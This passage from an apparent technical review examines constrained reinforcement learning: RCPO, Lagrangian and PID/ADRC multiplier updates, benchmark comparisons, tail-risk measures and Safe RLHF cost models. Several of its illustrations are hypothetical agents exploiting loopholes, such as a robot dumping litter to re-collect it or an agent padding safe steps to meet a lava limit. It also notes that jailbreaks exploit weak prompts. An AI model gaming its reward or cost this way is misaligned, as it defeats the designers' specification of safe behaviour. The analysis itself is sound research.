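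In OmniSafe's results, only two methods meet the limit on all 14 tasks, and both end an episode once its cost reaches that limit. On several tasks their cost is exactly 25.00 with no spread, because the stopping rule caps it. This works in a simulator, but a real robot in a dangerous place may not be able to end the episode.

It is also unclear how well these figures apply to RCPO as Tessler and colleagues described it. They used PPO for the robots and the actor-critic algorithm A2C for the rover, but OmniSafe lists its RCPO among second-order algorithms, which account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's choices. OmniSafe's version is most likely natural policy gradient, a second-order algorithm, with the library's standard multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* says that the library combines natural policy gradient with a multiplier, and RCPO is the only entry in the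 benchmark that fits this description.

OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian trains separate critics for reward and cost, whereas the original RCPO has a single critic. According to OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, PPO-Lagrangian also divides the penalised objective by 1 + λ, a step that isn't in the RCPO paper. If OmniSafe's RCPO shares these parts, comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian mainly compares two ways of updating a policy. The benchmark limits a plain sum of costs, so it doesn't test RCPO's main claimed advantage, handling constraints on averages or probabilities.

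Differences between implementations of the same method can be as large as differences between methods. OmniSafe compared its unconstrained PPO with the PPO in two other libraries. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, the average reward was 3,507 in OmniSafe, 5,075 in Stable-Baselines3 and 6,299 in Tianshou. On Swimmer, the highest average was seven times the lowest.

### Does a better multiplier update help?

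The most thorough test of multiplier updates so far comes from Spoor and colleagues, who published 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in March 2026. They used PPO-Lagrangian, not RCPO, but its standard multiplier update is the same as RCPO's. They compared it with the best of their 25 fixed weights and with the PID update of Stooke and colleagues, which sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · d)

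Here e is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excess, and d is the latest rise in cost. The constants K weight the three terms. With only the I term, the rule is essentially RCPO's.

Spoor and colleagues tested each task at two limits with 10 random seeds, and no method was consistently best. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the standard update earned 6.6 at a cost of 9.1, and the fixed weight earned 5.8 at a cost of 8.5. The PID update earned 22.3, but at a cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit. With a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded it:

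| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.8 |
| Standard update | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 25.5 ± 0.6 |
| PID update | 24.7 ± 0.7 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |

The standard update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while the PID update and the fixed weight each did so in 9. This is a much fairer test of hand-tuning than the four weights in the RCPO paper, and the multiplier learned with the standard update still kept to the limit more often than the fixed weight. The comparison is less fair to PID, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of its constants and switched off the derivative term.

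Within a single task, the reward lost by tightening the limit depends on how tight the limit already is. On the Hopper velocity task, the loss is sharp when the allowed cost is below about 25 or above about 300, but much smaller in between. A benchmark with a single limit therefore tests only one point on this trade-off.

Training settings also affect the results. At the same limit on PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 13.0 in OmniSafe's benchmark and 22.8 in the runs by Spoor and colleagues, who used the same library. They trained for 3.5 times as long, with larger networks and an extra step to balance the gradients of reward and cost. A new method could appear to beat PPO-Lagrangian by a wide margin just because it was trained with these settings and compared with OmniSafe's figures.

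A more recent remedy uses another tool from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed limit in the multiplier's update with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, so large early violations don't cause abrupt changes in the multiplier. The method also estimates how far the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or changes in the policy, and compensates for it. With a fixed target and suitable constants, the update rule reduces to PID.

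On RacecarGoal, a navigation task with a simulated car, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit. With PPO as the base algorithm, the share was 81% for the standard update, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With two other base algorithms, DDPG and TD3, the share was only three or four percentage points lower for ADRC than for the standard update. Even with PPO, the average training cost under ADRC was 30.1, above the limit of 25. The paper's results for another task, CarPush, are less reliable, because most of them reappear in its appendix as results for CarGoal, in some cases with the labels of the standard and PID updates swapped.

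The share of episodes above the limit is also a questionable measure for these methods. The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy whose average is at the limit will exceed it in many episodes. In the paper's result for DDPG with the standard update on RacecarCircle, the average cost is 25.03, almost exactly on target, yet 50.5% of episodes count as violations. The measure favours methods that stay well below the limit, whether or not they control the average better.

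This matters for the direct comparison with RCPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran on two velocity tasks with three random seeds each:

| Task | Method | Training episodes above limit | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RCPO | 18.3% | 2,297 ± 666 | 15.0 ± 8.8 |
| HalfCheetah | RCPO with ADRC | 0.0% | 1,642 ± 211 | 10.2 ± 3.5 |
| Hopper | RCPO | 37.6% | 1,555 ± 223 | 37.5 ± 24.4 |
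| Hopper | RCPO with ADRC | 2.6% | 1,249 ± 220 | 9.3 ± 5.2 |

ADRC nearly eliminates violations during training, which is valuable if training takes place on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues' final results for RCPO don't support their claim that learning is just as good with the added safety. On HalfCheetah, RCPO ends within the limit with or without ADRC, but earns 40% more reward without it. On Hopper, plain RCPO earns more but breaks the limit, so ADRC is arguably better there. That result is uncertain, though, because in OmniSafe's benchmark RCPO's cost on the same Hopper task is 11.1, well within the limit.

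In both tasks, the ADRC version uses less than half of its cost budget. Plain RCPO with a limit of 10 might achieve similar results, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Judging a claim to beat RCPO

A convincing comparison would therefore test each method at several limits on each task. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits of 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, for example, and 5, 200 and 400 for the Hopper velocity task. Plotting reward against the cost each method reached would also show whether a method looks safer only because it aims for a lower cost.

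The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. According to OmniSafe, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit. Zhang and colleagues tried five speeds for ADRC's moving target on RacecarGoal with PPO, and the share of episodes above the limit ranged from 33% to 63%. All five results were below the PID update's 79%, but the comparison includes only one setting each for PID and the standard update.

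Results should also cover all of training and include both the average excess over the limit and the share of episodes above it. Two methods can end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of crashes, which final scores alone don't show. A paper that reports beating "RCPO" should specify the policy update, critics and cost measure used in the version it tested, since the version in a standard library may share little with the original beyond a learned multiplier.

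## What do constraints add to the specification of safe behaviour, and what do they leave out?

Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement-learning agents often exploit loopholes in their reward, and that constraints may solve this problem. Their experiments limit motor torque and a rover's crashes. Neither task had a known loophole for the constraint to close, so the results don't show whether a constraint stops an agent from exploiting one.

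A constraint can make up for something the reward omits if the designer has noticed the omission and knows how to measure it. Forward speed is a sensible reward for a walking robot, but it ignores wear on the motors, which a torque limit can reduce. Loopholes that the designer hasn't foreseen are harder to prevent. A hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it collects might empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same litter again. A torque limit wouldn't prevent this, and although a limit on emptying the bin indoors would, a designer who had thought of that could also have corrected the reward.

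### What a limit adds

The clearest gain is that a limit has units and a designer can check it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for keeping safety requirements separate from the task reward, because making a system safe in engineering means constraining its behaviour to keep it away from hazards. With a fixed penalty weight, a designer can't tell before training how safe the policy will be. They add that a fixed weight doesn't address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. Stating a limit removes the need to choose a weight, whichever algorithm enforces it. It makes training safer only if the algorithm keeps the policy within the limit during learning, which RCPO doesn't do.

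Ray and colleagues also conjecture that safety requirements carry over between tasks more easily than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both. The multiplier would have to be relearned for each task, because it depends on how much reward the agent gains by taking risks.

Setting a separate limit for each requirement becomes more useful as the number of requirements grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video-game characters to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights per requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, every weight produced a policy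 that met it, and many of these policies also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

A limit also keeps its meaning when the reward changes scale. In the earlier torque example, a weight of 1.5 holds torque at the limit of 0.25. If the reward is ten times larger, the same weight lets torque rise to 0.925. The constrained solution is still 0.25, now with a multiplier of 15. The table shows how scale affects the search for the multiplier, with a step size of 0.5 and an agent that finds the best torque after every update:

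| Reward multiplied by | Torque with a fixed weight of 1.5 | Multiplier that gives 0.25 | Updates until torque is within 0.0025 of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | never settles |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 15 | 226 |

With the smallest reward, each update overshoots and the torque keeps jumping from one side of the limit to the other.

Better tuning could fix a problem of scale, but in some tasks, like that of the two-gait robot, no fixed weight on the cost singles out the best policy that meets the constraint. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and its average cost may not exceed 0.25. Its average reward and average cost both equal the probability that it takes the risk, so the best policy within the limit takes the risk a quarter of the time. With a fixed weight on the cost,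 the agent does best by always taking the risk if the weight is below 1 and never taking it if the weight is above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, all policies tie.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why ties between policies are likely to be widespread. An unconstrained problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the best policy under a constraint often has to randomise. In those cases, the correct multiplier gives the random policy the same penalised reward as at least one deterministic policy. They conclude that constraints can specify tasks that no weighted sum of rewards can.

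This extra power comes from the limit and doesn't depend on learning the multiplier. If a designer penalises only the excess of the average cost over the limit, with a fixed weight w, the agent earns

p − w · max(0, p − 0.25)

For any w above 1, this function has a single maximum at p = 0.25. The designer still has to state the limit, and the program has to measure an average over many episodes, so a penalty on individual steps can't replace it.

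The example also shows that a limit works as an allowance. When taking more risk raises the reward, the best feasible policy takes as much risk as the limit permits, so a 1% limit on crashes produces a rover that crashes in 1% of its runs. A penalty would continue to reward every further reduction in crashes. Ray and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of constraints, because they think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which more safety is unnecessary. The existence of such a point seems more plausible for motor wear than for injuries.

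### Choosing what to measure

The main objection to constraints, which Ray and colleagues discuss at length, is that someone still has to write the cost and choose the limit, and that an agent can exploit a poor cost as easily as a poor reward.

In the torque experiments, for example, a robot could meet the limit of 25% mean torque by using 50% torque half of the time and none the rest of the time. If wear grows with the square of torque, the motors would wear twice as fast as under a steady 25%.

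Roy and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary cost functions can again lead to unforeseen behaviour. They recommend costs that equal 1 on each step where a given event occurs and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a rate, such as touching lava on at most 1% of steps, and the designer doesn't need a trial run to learn the normal range of costs.

Event costs are easier to understand, but an agent can still exploit them. A character that spends 5 of its 100 steps in lava breaks a 1% limit on time in lava. If it then waits on safe ground for another 400 steps, it meets the limit with the same exposure to lava. A designer who noticed this loophole could close it by limiting the number of lava steps per episode.

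A complete list of prohibitions can leave out the purpose of the task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the agent met all of them but failed the task entirely. It learned to complete the task while meeting the constraints only after they added another constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

Costs often register a failure only once it happens. In driving simulators, for example, the cost usually appears only when the car collides with something. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to get earlier warnings from CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a text. They compared each frame with descriptions of good driving and of imminent crashes, then added the good-driving score to the reward and used the crash score to update the multiplier.

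With the CLIP signals, the share of episodes with more than four times the allowed cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest of three driving settings, barely changed on the middle one, and rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. Part of the gain on the hardest setting may come from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes there had no cost and very little reward, against 5.2% without the signals. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming found no CLIP score that rose in the 40 steps before a collision, and the crash score had almost no effect on the multiplier. A general-purpose model therefore didn't provide the missing warning, at least when it scored single frames.

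### Averages and rare disasters

A limit on average cost allows brief or rare violations, even if the cost is well chosen. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, give the example of a walking robot that meets a minimum average speed while its actual speed fluctuates. Their agent minimises cost subject to a minimum on reward, which reverses the usual roles. They train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, assuming that similar states need similar multipliers. But each state's requirement still applies to the expected return from that state onwards, so good steps later can make up for a bad one now.

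Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones. But multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers. Raising the penalty in one state also raises it in safe states nearby, and as the policy moves elsewhere the network can forget penalties that are still needed. Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which responds immediately, while the multiplier lags behind. It also computes a target multiplier for each state and trains the network to match it:

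target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) measures future violations from state s, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. The multipliers provably converge under standard assumptions. In this strict form, the constraint requires that no violation ever follows from any starting state. In some problems no policy can meet this requirement, for example if a car starts at full speed a metre from a wall.

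Limiting tail risk is a compromise between limiting the average cost and guaranteeing safety in every state. The usual measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of episodes. It distinguishes the two policies from the first section that both average 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, because in their worst 1% of episodes one averages 50 unsafe steps and the other averages 1. The disadvantage is that it must be estimated from few episodes, since a batch of 1,000 has only ten in the worst 1%.

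Tail measures depend on whole episodes, so they pose the same difficulty for a critic as RCPO's original constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) avoids this difficulty by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state. The policy and the critic's estimates can then depend on how much of the allowance is left. The method handles both failure probabilities and conditional value at risk.

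Designers also choose how to penalize a policy for exceeding its constraint budget. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is used up, and aims for a policy that almost surely never exceeds it. The 2026 method uses a bounded penalty instead, which allows proofs of bounds on lost reward and total violation but gives up the aim of almost surely staying within budget.

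### Violations in training, changes afterwards

RCPO's multiplier rises only when the policy violates the constraint. Tessler and colleagues used such a small step size on the robots that raising the multiplier by 0.1 takes violations that add up to 200,000 in the program's units of torque. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expect that some tasks, especially those involving people, will be too hard to simulate well enough, and that training will move to the real world.

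Learning from constraint violations works much better for frequent, minor violations than for rare disasters. If the acceptable rate is one crash in a million episodes, a policy that meets the limit crashes far too seldom for the agent to learn anything from its crashes.

Tessler and colleagues suggest combining RCPO with CPO to keep policies feasible during training. But CPO's guarantees would then apply to the guiding penalty, not the original limit.

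The constraint also guarantees nothing if conditions change after training. It limits an average over the states and events of the training environment, and RCPO stops updating the multiplier when training ends. Suppose a robot has learned a gait with a mean torque of 0.25, then has to carry a load that requires 30% more torque for the same gait. Its mean torque rises to 0.325, and the policy isn't updated to bring it back down. The experiments described above don't test this case. Roy and colleagues restrict their method to environments that stay the same, and Tetteh and Fleming tested their driving policies on scenarios from the training pool.

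One option is to keep updating the multiplier during use, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. Their agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs. The tests used the training environment, and the proof assumes that the policy responds optimally to every multiplier. In a changed environment, the multiplier would still change after violations, but the policy might respond wrongly. The correction also comes only after a violation, which is acceptable for time quotas but not for crashes.

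### Safe RLHF and the learned cost

Ray and colleagues answered the objection about hand-written costs by arguing that an agent can learn its costs from people. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on it. Dai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the others. The cost model was trained to give harmful answers costs above zero and harmless answers costs below zero. The language model then maximised reward under a limit on average cost, with a learned multiplier on the cost.

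Crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The learned multiplier gave better results than any of them, including the best two, 1 and 2. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop reflects the whole procedure, because each round also used new human judgments and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

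Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but settled for limiting the average because the stricter requirement is hard to enforce. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can meet this average limit while still giving unsafe answers. For example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets the limit although the second answer is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, the starting model met the average limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it safer.

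One alternative counts only costs above zero, so very safe answers can't compensate for unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell. But the measured excess is then never negative, so a multiplier updated from it can never fall. Constraining an average over training prompts also gives little protection against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because attackers look for the prompts where the model is weakest.

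*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 method replaces the limit on average cost with a probabilistic guarantee. This guarantee still applies only to the learned cost, which may be wrong.

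In Safe RLHF, the multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness, and the cost model determines which answers count as harmful. By the third round, the cost model classified 85.9% of test answers correctly. When it classifies a harmless answer as harmful, a higher multiplier only pushes the language model further away from that answer. The cost limit is also harder to interpret than a physical limit, such as a quarter of maximum torque, because the meaning of zero cost depends on what the cost model has learned from its labels.

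*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock and was told to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, well into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues partly blame training on comparisons, which forces the model to rank even harmless answers by harm. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

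Their own cost model is a classifier trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. It agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, and evaluators preferred the resulting language model to existing ones about 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The two classifiers differ in their training data and labels, so it is unclear whether training on comparisons helps or hurts.

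Pandit and colleagues also replace the learned multiplier with a fixed weight on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, the same form as the penalty in the two-action example. They prove that this excess stays below ε if the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. The weight therefore depends on reward scale again, and rewards ten times larger need a weight ten times larger. In practice they choose a moderate weight without reference to the largest reward, so the proof may not cover the models they trained.

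With the weight fixed, the labels define most of what counts as safe behaviour. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's intention, and leave intention to future work. The same answer therefore gets the same label whether a toxicology student or a poisoner asked the question, and changing the weight can't distinguish the two cases.
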